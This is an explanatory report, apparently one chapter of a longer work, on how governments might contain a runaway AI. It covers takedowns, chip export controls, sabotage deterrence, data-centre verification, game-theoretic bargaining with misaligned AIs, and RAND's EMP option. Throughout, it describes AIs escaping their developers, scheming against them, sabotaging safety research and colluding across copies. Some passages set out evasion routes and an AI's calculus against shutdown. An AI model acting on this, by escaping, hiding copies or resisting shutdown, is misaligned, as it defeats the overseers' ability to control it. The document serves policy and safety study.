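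Like some smart contracts on Ethereum, a runaway AI might have nobody who can change it or call it back. Ethereum runs each contract on thousands of computers at once, so seizing one computer doesn't stop the contract. A copy of an AI, however, runs on particular machines that have owners, even if the program doesn't. A court can order an owner to disconnect a machine, and police can seize it with a warrant.

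The law can also reach the AI's money. The Treasury might struggle to impose sanctions on funds in which no foreign person has an interest. But American prosecutors can bring a forfeiture case against property itself when it comes from a crime, without first convicting an owner. They would still need a way to seize it.

If someone steals a developer's weights, the developer keeps its legal rights in them, so it can sue people who knowingly hold a copy, but those rights don't give it a way to switch the copy off. The ruling in *Van Loon* interpreted one sanctions law and did not decide that ownerless software is beyond every law. It binds federal trial courts in only three states.

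It also does not protect the people who create such software. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other, more serious charges. Someone who deliberately releases an AI that nobody can recall might similarly face charges or lawsuits. That could deter others from doing the same, but it would not stop the AI already released.

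An AI would be much more like Tornado Cash if it could run across a decentralised network of the kind that Moltbunker advertises. Each participant would still be a person or company within some court's reach. But if thousands of participants could replace one another, a court order against any one of them would achieve little, and victims would need help from courts and police in many countries at once.

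## Economic and military pressure on another country's AI project

A government may refuse to help foreign courts and police, and almost certainly will if it owns the AI or protects the company that does. Other states can then try to cut the project off from foreign supplies, threaten to damage it, or negotiate an agreement to halt it.

### Controls on chips and on renting them

Chips are the easiest AI input for outsiders to restrict, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones, whereas data and research ideas can cross a border unnoticed. An export control forbids companies to send listed goods to certain places or customers without a government licence. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The controls also cover chips made in other countries, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia,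 because the United States claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology.

Until recently these rules mostly restricted the hardware itself. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one outside China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their capacity to Chinese technology companies. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November to stop companies from getting around the existing controls in this way (BIS, 2026).

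The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that serves companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or their subsidiaries. The requirement applies when the data centre provides these customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

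An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. It also covers chips that a company exported lawfully and later put to a restricted use. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Exporters also need a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The United States may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

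The rule's weakest part is probably the condition that the supplier must know who will use the chips. Shell companies can hide a customer's real owner, so enforcement depends on cloud providers checking identities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power. Enforcement also depends on BIS, a Commerce Department agency that may not have wanted the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, takes this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end".

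Early evidence suggests that losing rented chips would slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later. These claims all come from unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot may also keep some overseas access, since the rule allows licences and exempts smaller amounts of computing.

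Chips are only part of the explanation for Z.AI's delay. One of these people attributed it partly to American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, a model a quarter of the planned size, and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, a developer can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better methods, which export controls on chips cannot block.

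### Smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. This figure combines two estimates. The first, 530,000, is based on indictments and press reports about chips that left legitimate channels, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, 700,000, is the number of illicit sellers in China multiplied by their likely sales.

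The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both involve a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists may have detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres, account for about 90% of the documented total. Most of the allegations are still unproven in court.

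Trade records are a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Sellers can advertise restricted chips openly in China because selling them there is legal, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, identified direct purchases by universities and research institutes as another likely route.

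The US government also opened a legal route in January 2026, when it began to allow case-by-case sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think tank analysis, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so exporting that many would supply more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

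The controls still seem to hold China back considerably. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

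### The next model and the one already running

Chip controls can delay a model that a rival has not trained yet, because training takes far more chips at once than running the finished model. The model described earlier, with 5 terabytes of weights, needs at least 64 H100s to run. A foreign data centre could run eleven copies of it for a Chinese company without reaching the new rule's threshold.

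Export controls cannot remove chips already in China. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, its total stock at the end of 2025 was equal to about two million H100s, enough in theory to run some 30,000 copies of such a model. Export controls would limit how many copies could run alongside China's other uses of its chips, and over the years they would make failed chips harder to replace, but they would not stop any particular copy.

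The remote-access rule can sometimes do more, because it applies to hosts as well as exports. If the dangerous AI runs on rented machines in Malaysia, the host can shut it down, and the threat to the host's future chip supply gives it a reason to. But a customer with 90 days' notice has plenty of time to copy the weights back to its own country.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't cut off the supply of chips to a rival's AI project may threaten to damage the project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

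"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that rivals can deter a state from racing to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the state loses control of the AI, everybody is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. The rivals have a strong motive to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they have the means, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. A state that expected this would not make the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

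Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how the attacks might escalate. The last column considers a case they do not treat separately, a model that has finished training:

| Step | Examples | Probable effect on a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, phones and files | None, but it may reveal where copies are |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, corrupting training, making chips fail more often | Little, unless the saboteur can alter the copies in use |
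| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling cooling or power | Stops copies at that site until repairs or a move |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Destroys copies at that site |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening other assets | Depends on whether the rival gives in |

The early steps work best during training. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer may not realise that a disappointing result was sabotage. Once the weights exist, the owner can keep copies in many places, and a saboteur would have to find them all.

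Deterrence also requires that rivals can see what the project is doing and that its facilities stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that spies could watch most companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. A developer could bury its data centre, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They would like states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

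Each side must also know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centres that only serve customers. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design their own successors without human researchers. The threat has to be credible, so each state must make its readiness to act widely known. The decisions must rest with governments that respond rationally to threats, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They also propose building data centres far from cities, to limit deaths if deterrence fails.

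### Whether the threat would work

These conditions are demanding. Suppose a government expects to gain *G* if its project succeeds and to lose *C* if rivals stop it, and thinks they will stop it with probability *s*. It will hold back only if *sC* is greater than (1 − *s*)*G*, or equivalently if *s* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If the expected gain is nine times the possible loss, the government must think rivals are more than 90% likely to succeed. But if rivals have an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, an 80% chance of then deciding to attack and an 80% chance that the attack works, their combined chance of stopping it is only about 51%. That would deter a government only if the expected gain were roughly equal to the possible loss, or smaller.

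Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals would notice another country's advances in time to respond. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough in methods may leave no such trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers in early 2025 with a model that needed less computing power than they had thought necessary.

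It is also unclear what rivals should watch for. Hendrycks and colleagues define an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous research, not AI-assisted research, but developers may move gradually from assisted to autonomous work, with no single event to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued for drawing the line earlier, because by the time a recursion is visible there may be too little time to stop it. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would prohibit more ordinary work, so states would be less willing to accept or enforce it.

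Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that attacks would be reliable enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, gives their view some support. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching. A year's delay might matter more in AI, where progress is faster, but the attacker would have to keep finding new ways in.

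Analysts at the RAND research institute, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to the nuclear comparison. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project has to act first, based on a judgement about what the project might soon produce. If it waits, it may miss its chance, so in a crisis both sides have a reason to attack early. Governments may also be unwilling to act. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

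*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections. States can threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI, which raises *C* without requiring them to find every data centre. They can also use cyberattacks before considering missiles. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work despite imperfect information and some vagueness about thresholds, and that the alternatives are worse.

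The reply about thresholds is partly right, because a government that does not know exactly what would provoke an attack may avoid anything that might. But the same uncertainty can lead a rival to attack a harmless project. A threat against cities or power grids is also less believable, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The comparison with other strategies may be a reason to prefer deterrence, but it does not make a given act of sabotage more likely to work.

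Deterrence is most plausible against a huge training run at a known site, where spies have months to watch and the run can go wrong in many ways. If a model is already running in many places, a state could still threaten its owner into switching it off, but the state would then need a way to check that the owner had done so.

### What other states can see

Large data centres are difficult to hide because their chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images and compare it with building permits and hardware specifications. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this approach to a site in Inner Mongolia, and estimates that the site draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and holds chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI could tell that one building was operating because spinning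 fan blades left coloured smears in the images.

Satellites can also detect heat, but it doesn't reveal what the computers are doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Texas, in an area whose largest facility uses 700 megawatts, as much electricity as 300,000 homes. An AI data centre of that size would also show up in thermal images. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. At the ratio estimated for Horinger, a 100-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of about 48,000 H100s. Epoch AI also warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

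Spies and informants can reveal some of what satellites miss, especially in large projects. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 92%. With 20 people it is about 10%. A government that threatens its researchers' families could make each person much less likely to expose the project. A foreign state would also have to work out whether an informant was telling the truth.

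Some facts require access to the site or a device inside it:

| Question | From outside | With access to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Is a large data centre going up? | Usually, from images and permits | Yes |
| How much computing power does it have? | Roughly, from cooling, power and chip records | Yes, by counting chips |
| Is it running? | Usually, from fans and heat | Yes |
| Who uses it? | Sometimes, from informants or leaks | Yes, if customer records are honest |
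| Is it training a new model? | Seldom, without a spy | Probably, from logs, code or monitoring devices |
| Has the owner stopped every copy of a model? | No | Only at sites the inspectors know about |

Devices could do part of the inspectors' work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras to confirm that declared chips remain in place, and chips that report their own location. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The method needs a secret key that the owner cannot extract, and it would not cover smuggled chips that lack the feature or chips the rival makes itself.

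Owners may object that inspectors would steal their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site is building a forbidden model, an idea they call speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and the site's owner could try to deceive it, for example by feeding it false records.

### Checking an agreement to halt

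Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because each side would suspect the other of continuing to develop it in secret. Whether satellites and spies could confirm or dispel those suspicions depends on what the agreement prohibits.

A ban on new data centres above, say, 200 megawatts would be fairly easy to check without the other side's consent. Construction takes many months and is visible from orbit, and customs records and informants could provide further warning. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly relied on satellites to check their 1972 limits on missile launchers, and promised not to interfere with each other's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements.

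A ban on training more capable models would be much harder to check. The same building can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, with little change in its heat or electricity use. Outsiders could check the ban if both sides switched off their large data centres completely, because the fans would stop and the buildings would cool. That would also end most commercial use of AI, which governments would probably accept only in an emergency. To stop only the dangerous training, they would need inspectors or monitoring devices, which require the other side's consent. A rival could also divide its training among sites too small to attract attention, although coordinating them would slow the work and increase the number of people who knew about it.

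An agreement to stop a model that is already running is the hardest to check. At Horinger's ratio, 64 H100s' worth of chips would draw about 134 kilowatts, about as much as 60 homes. No satellite could detect that in a city. Even an inspector who watched an owner delete the weights could not rule out a copy stored elsewhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and the rival might accept them to avoid an attack on an ordinary data centre. Inspections would help with large training sites, which both sides already know about, but much less with a finished model, because the inspectors would not know where else to look for it.

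## Deterring or bargaining with the AI itself

Pressuring an AI's owner works only if the AI has one. If a copy of an AI escapes its developer and finds its own computing power, there is no government behind it to threaten or company to sue. People can hunt for the machines it runs on or try to give the AI itself a reason to behave differently.

Threats and offers make sense only if the AI has goals, that is, if it consistently steers towards some outcomes and away from others. It doesn't have to feel anything. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that deals can work as long as an AI responds to incentives.

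### What a threat or an offer requires

Deterrence and bargaining work only if the AI understands the terms and cares about what it stands to gain or lose. It must believe that the other side will carry out the threat or deliver the reward. It must also be able to make its copies keep to an agreement, since a promise from one copy achieves little if many others ignore it.

Today's models can easily understand the terms of a threat or an offer, but establishing what they care about is harder. Deleting a copy is a weak threat if the AI cares only about some result that other copies can bring about just as well, and money is a weak reward if nobody will sell the AI what it wants. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes that people can deal with an AI if it behaves better when they make an offer and responds to whether they keep their word. Ants fail this modest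 test because, although honey lures them, they will follow the next drop just as readily if someone takes the first one away.

The arithmetic of a threat is simple. Let *G* be what the AI gains by defying a demand, *L* what it loses if punishment follows, and *p* the chance of punishment as the AI sees it. Defiance pays only if

*G* > *pL*

An AI that could steal $10,000 but has $50,000 of savings at stake should leave the money alone if it thinks the chance of losing those savings is above 20%.

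The loss, *L*, is the difference between what the AI keeps by complying and what it keeps after punishment. If the AI expects someone to freeze its savings whatever it does, *L* is zero, and no chance of punishment is high enough to deter it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law puts every misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developer does not want, in much the same position. Its owner can legally delete or retrain it at any time and has good commercial reasons to do so, so fines and criminal penalties add nothing to what the AI already expects. On this argument, threats can deter an AI only if it has something to lose.

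### Conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model the situation as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are invented, and what matters is how they compare:

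| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the humans do, the AI gets more by attacking. If they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

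The model is meant for moderately powerful AIs, which people cannot reliably control but which would face real risks in a fight. It assumes that attacking is better than being attacked and that each side gains by permanently disabling the other. These are strong assumptions, since an AI with modest aims might prefer a peaceful payoff of 3,000 to a fight for everything, in which case there would be no dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

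### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can do better if they meet again and again, because each can punish the other later for cheating now. The standard analysis uses four payoffs:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a player gets by cheating a partner who cooperates.
- *R*, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each player gets when both cheat.
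- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating with a cheat.

A sale without an enforceable contract is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein give it the payoffs *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

Suppose that each player cooperates until the other cheats, and never cooperates again after that. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. Constant cooperation brings *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, a total of *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good if

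*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these values, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A player who cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one does best by staying honest. *S* isn't in the formula because neither player keeps cooperating with a known cheat. A player also gives the next round less weight if they think the relationship might end, so an AI that expects its owner to replace it soon has less reason to keep its word.

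This reasoning applies when one side breaks a sale agreement, but not when it destroys the other side, because nobody would be left to punish the attacker. Salib and Goldstein therefore compare a trade worth 3 in every round with an attack that brings 5,000 and ends the game. Peace is the better choice if trade lasts at least 1,667 rounds, by which point it has brought in 5,001.

That count treats a payoff in the distant future as worth as much as one today. A footnote in the article says that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only of very patient players. Endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight the AI gives each round relative to the one before, and this reaches 5,000 only if *w* is at least 0.9994. At a weight of 0.99, trade is worth 300 however long it lasts. If there were one round a day, the AI would have to value a deal a year away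 at about 80% of the same deal today. Larger trades require less patience, and at 300 a round a weight of 0.94 would be enough.

### Rights to contract, own property and sue

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. A contract removes the temptation to cheat in a sale, because a court can make the cheater pay. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. The right to sue stops people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy the AI. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

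A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because the winner of a conflict could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small deals, and the hope is that each side would gain more from many such deals than it could by fighting.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would not be enough on its own. People would lose whatever the AI gained from it, so they would be tempted to withdraw it. A change in the payoffs could also make the right not worth granting. Suppose an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make obedience as good for the AI as rebellion, people would have to give up at least 1,000, and they would end up with less than the 3,000 they could have had by leaving the AI alone.

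Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by hiring them, if doing the work itself would use up something it needs for more valuable work. The article's example is an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of chips. Computing time spent steering a repair robot is lost to the search, so the AI pays people to maintain its servers. If it were short of energy instead, people would be using the resource it needed most, and it would do better to seize the power supply. The case for rights therefore depends on which resource runs short, and nobody knows which one will.

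There is some evidence from human conflicts that trade can promote peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to an AI that can copy itself and might expect to become vastly more capable than its human trading partners.

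Only lawmakers could create such rights, and they would be hard to apply to a runaway copy. Its developer might still own the weights, and the AI would have to identify itself to use a court, which could help the police find it.

### Incentives that a developer can build in

One incentive for AIs that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014) is the threat of punishment by other agents. An AI among agents of similar power may obey the law, much as companies do, because the others would punish violations. Bostrom doubted that this would hold once a single AI became far stronger than everybody else.

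Another method is to give the AI the goal of collecting reward tokens, secret codes that people release in return for good work. Cryptography stops the AI from forging them. But the AI may not trust people to release the codes, and it might get more of them by seizing the supply. People must also judge the quality of the work, which becomes harder as the AI surpasses them. Only a developer could use this method, because it requires choosing the AI's goal.

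*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. For example, an AI that valued resources at the square root of their amount would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. To that AI, a certain payment of 1% of what a successful rebellion would bring would be worth 10% as much as the full gain, so it would accept the payment unless it thought rebellion had more than a 10% chance of success. An AI that valued every unit equally would rebel at anything above 1%.

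### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it with a stronger model, which may well have different goals. It therefore has a reason to help people stop its successors, and people have a reason to offer it something in return.

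In exchange for payment, the AI could demonstrate its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, or reveal the signals its copies use to collude. The AI cannot enforce a contract itself, so a foundation would hold the payment, and its trustees would be responsible for serving the AI's interests within the law. Most of the money might stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

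Much of this requires the developer:

| Part of the deal | What a developer can do | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a reward | Provide money or computing time, or preserve the model's weights | Provide money, or computing time on its own machines |
| Show that the offer is real | Reserve a special marker for messages in which it never lies | Pay at once, in a form it cannot take back |
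| Inform other copies | Train the model on documents about the deal | Publish the terms and hope that the copies read them |
| Check the AI's conduct | Search stored records and study the model's internal activity | Check whatever the AI hands over |

An outsider should therefore buy things it can check immediately, such as a working demonstration of a security flaw or the locations of other copies of the AI. It could also offer the AI a sanctuary. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mentions one for AIs that have escaped from laboratories and would rather retire on an allowance than try to seize power. At the rental prices given earlier, a year's computing time for one small model would probably cost much less than the damage from a serious break-in.

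Offering an escaped AI a comfortable retirement could give other AIs a reason to escape, so the terms would have to be worse than those an AI could get by cooperating with its developer. A reader of the taxonomy commented that a government that took the risk seriously would strongly disapprove of private negotiations with AIs known to be misaligned.

### Whether the AI would believe the offer

Developers test models in invented situations and can train them on false documents, so an AI has good reason to suspect that a real offer is another test. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, current models have no source of information that is secure against human tampering. The paper suggests that AIs that do advanced AI research may be easier to convince, because they would know how hard a given piece of evidence was to fake.

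Even an honest company may be unable to keep its promises to an AI. A comment on Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that no company can guarantee how people will treat its models in the distant future, and that promising this might damage human credibility.

When outsiders offer an AI a deal, it may trust them more than it trusts its developer, because they cannot retrain it or switch it off and so have less power to deceive it. But the offer reaches the AI as text from a stranger, which developers train their agents to ignore.

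The less the AI trusts people, the more trade has to be worth. With contracts, Salib and Goldstein find two stable outcomes: both sides trade, or both attack because each expects the other to. Suppose that lasting trade is worth *V* to the AI, and that it thinks people will keep the peace with probability *q*. Peace is then worth *qV*, while attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Peace is at least as good if

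*q* ≥ 1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

The AI must be at least 50% confident that people will keep the peace if trade is worth 6,000, but only about 17% confident if trade is worth 10,000.

People can also try to raise an AI's confidence that they will keep their side of a deal. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights while they are still too weak to demand them, because giving up something valuable is better evidence of good faith than a promise. Redwood Research recommends building a track record through deals in which the AI can show an improvement right away and people pay it immediately.

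### Whether copies count as one party

Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AIs as one player because, they argue, copies with identical goals act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. That may be right for exact copies of a model with consistent goals. But a model may pursue different goals under different instructions, and people can retrain copies of an open-weight model in different ways. If many copies decided independently, at least one would probably break a promise, even if each was very unlikely to.

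How much this matters depends on the deal. A single copy can provide evidence of misalignment, but a promise not to seize power only works if nearly all copies keep it. Rewarding each copy for its own conduct would help, but an outsider would need a way to tell the copies apart. If the outsider punished every copy for what one had done, the others would have less reason to keep the deal.

### Whether the bargain would last

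An AI that expects to grow stronger can accept a deal now and break it later. People who foresee this have a reason to attack first, while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a strong AI loses something by fighting. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, and a peaceful division could give both more.

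Because war is wasteful, a peaceful division is still possible at other odds, but the terms change. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 80%, it could expect 64% from a war and people could expect 16%. People would have to settle for between 16% and 36%, whatever share they had agreed on earlier. Each new bargain would be worse for people as the AI's odds improved.

Property rights could help an AI gain power faster, because a rich AI can buy chips, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting it rights would at worst delay the conflict. They accept that the delay would be harmful if the AI used it to become unbeatable, so they oppose giving AIs rights to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. AIs might also have to report how they use computing power and share copies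 of their weights. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or be barred from some kinds of trade.

The claim that rights would only delay a conflict depends on the assumption that a conflict is almost certain without them. If the AI would have stayed peaceful without rights, or if people could have contained it, they would have made it richer for no benefit. It is also hard to decide how easily people should be able to cancel the rights. An AI has little reason to rely on rights that people can easily cancel, but if people cannot cancel them, a mistake could be permanent. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would override the rights after a frightening attack by AIs. That is plausible, but an AI could foresee it too, and might worry about losing its rights because of what another AI had done.

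The duty to share weights could matter a great deal for a runaway AI, because it would give the authorities access to the AI's internals that they otherwise lack. The AI would have a reason to accept this duty only if it gained more from legal work than from hiding. An offer of rights would therefore work best alongside takedowns and frozen accounts, which make hiding less rewarding.

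## Shutting down networks and hardware on a large scale

If an AI spreads faster than suppliers can remove its copies and ignores every threat and offer, a government could consider disabling the networks and machines that the copies need, even though everyone else needs them too. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three ways to do this: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and sending other AI programs against the rogue one.

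The paper covers only emergencies in which the AI is spreading worldwide and an imminent catastrophe is likely. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer wrote it because people often propose "wild options" without working out whether they would succeed or do more harm than good.

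### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of molecules in the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an intense pulse of radio waves. Slower effects follow, including one that drives large currents through power lines. Vermeer focuses on the first, very fast pulse because it does the most direct damage to electronics.

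The pulse creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. On the ground, its strength can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. That can permanently damage small components. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable. A bigger bomb hardly increases the pulse's peak strength, which levels off near 50,000 volts per metre.

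Buildings weaken the pulse because their walls reflect or absorb part of it. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, so the same centimetre of wire would receive only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry provide less protection, but it is still significant. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, so the pulse might not damage the machines that matter most to the AI.

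Nobody can be certain how much damage the pulse would do unless someone sets one off. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the pulse knocked out some street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. The electronics of 1962 are a poor guide to how a pulse would affect a modern data centre.

A government would also need a great many bombs. A higher explosion reaches a wider area but produces a weaker field. To reach peak strength on the ground, a bomb must generally explode less than 100 kilometres up, and only about 100,000 square kilometres then receive more than three-quarters of that strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If the government had to cover a tenth of it, the number of explosions would be

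(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150

Vermeer offers this as an extreme illustration. The number of explosions needed depends on where the AI is running and how strong a pulse would stop it. Covering the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long. An AI that survived the first explosions could use the gaps to prepare for the rest.

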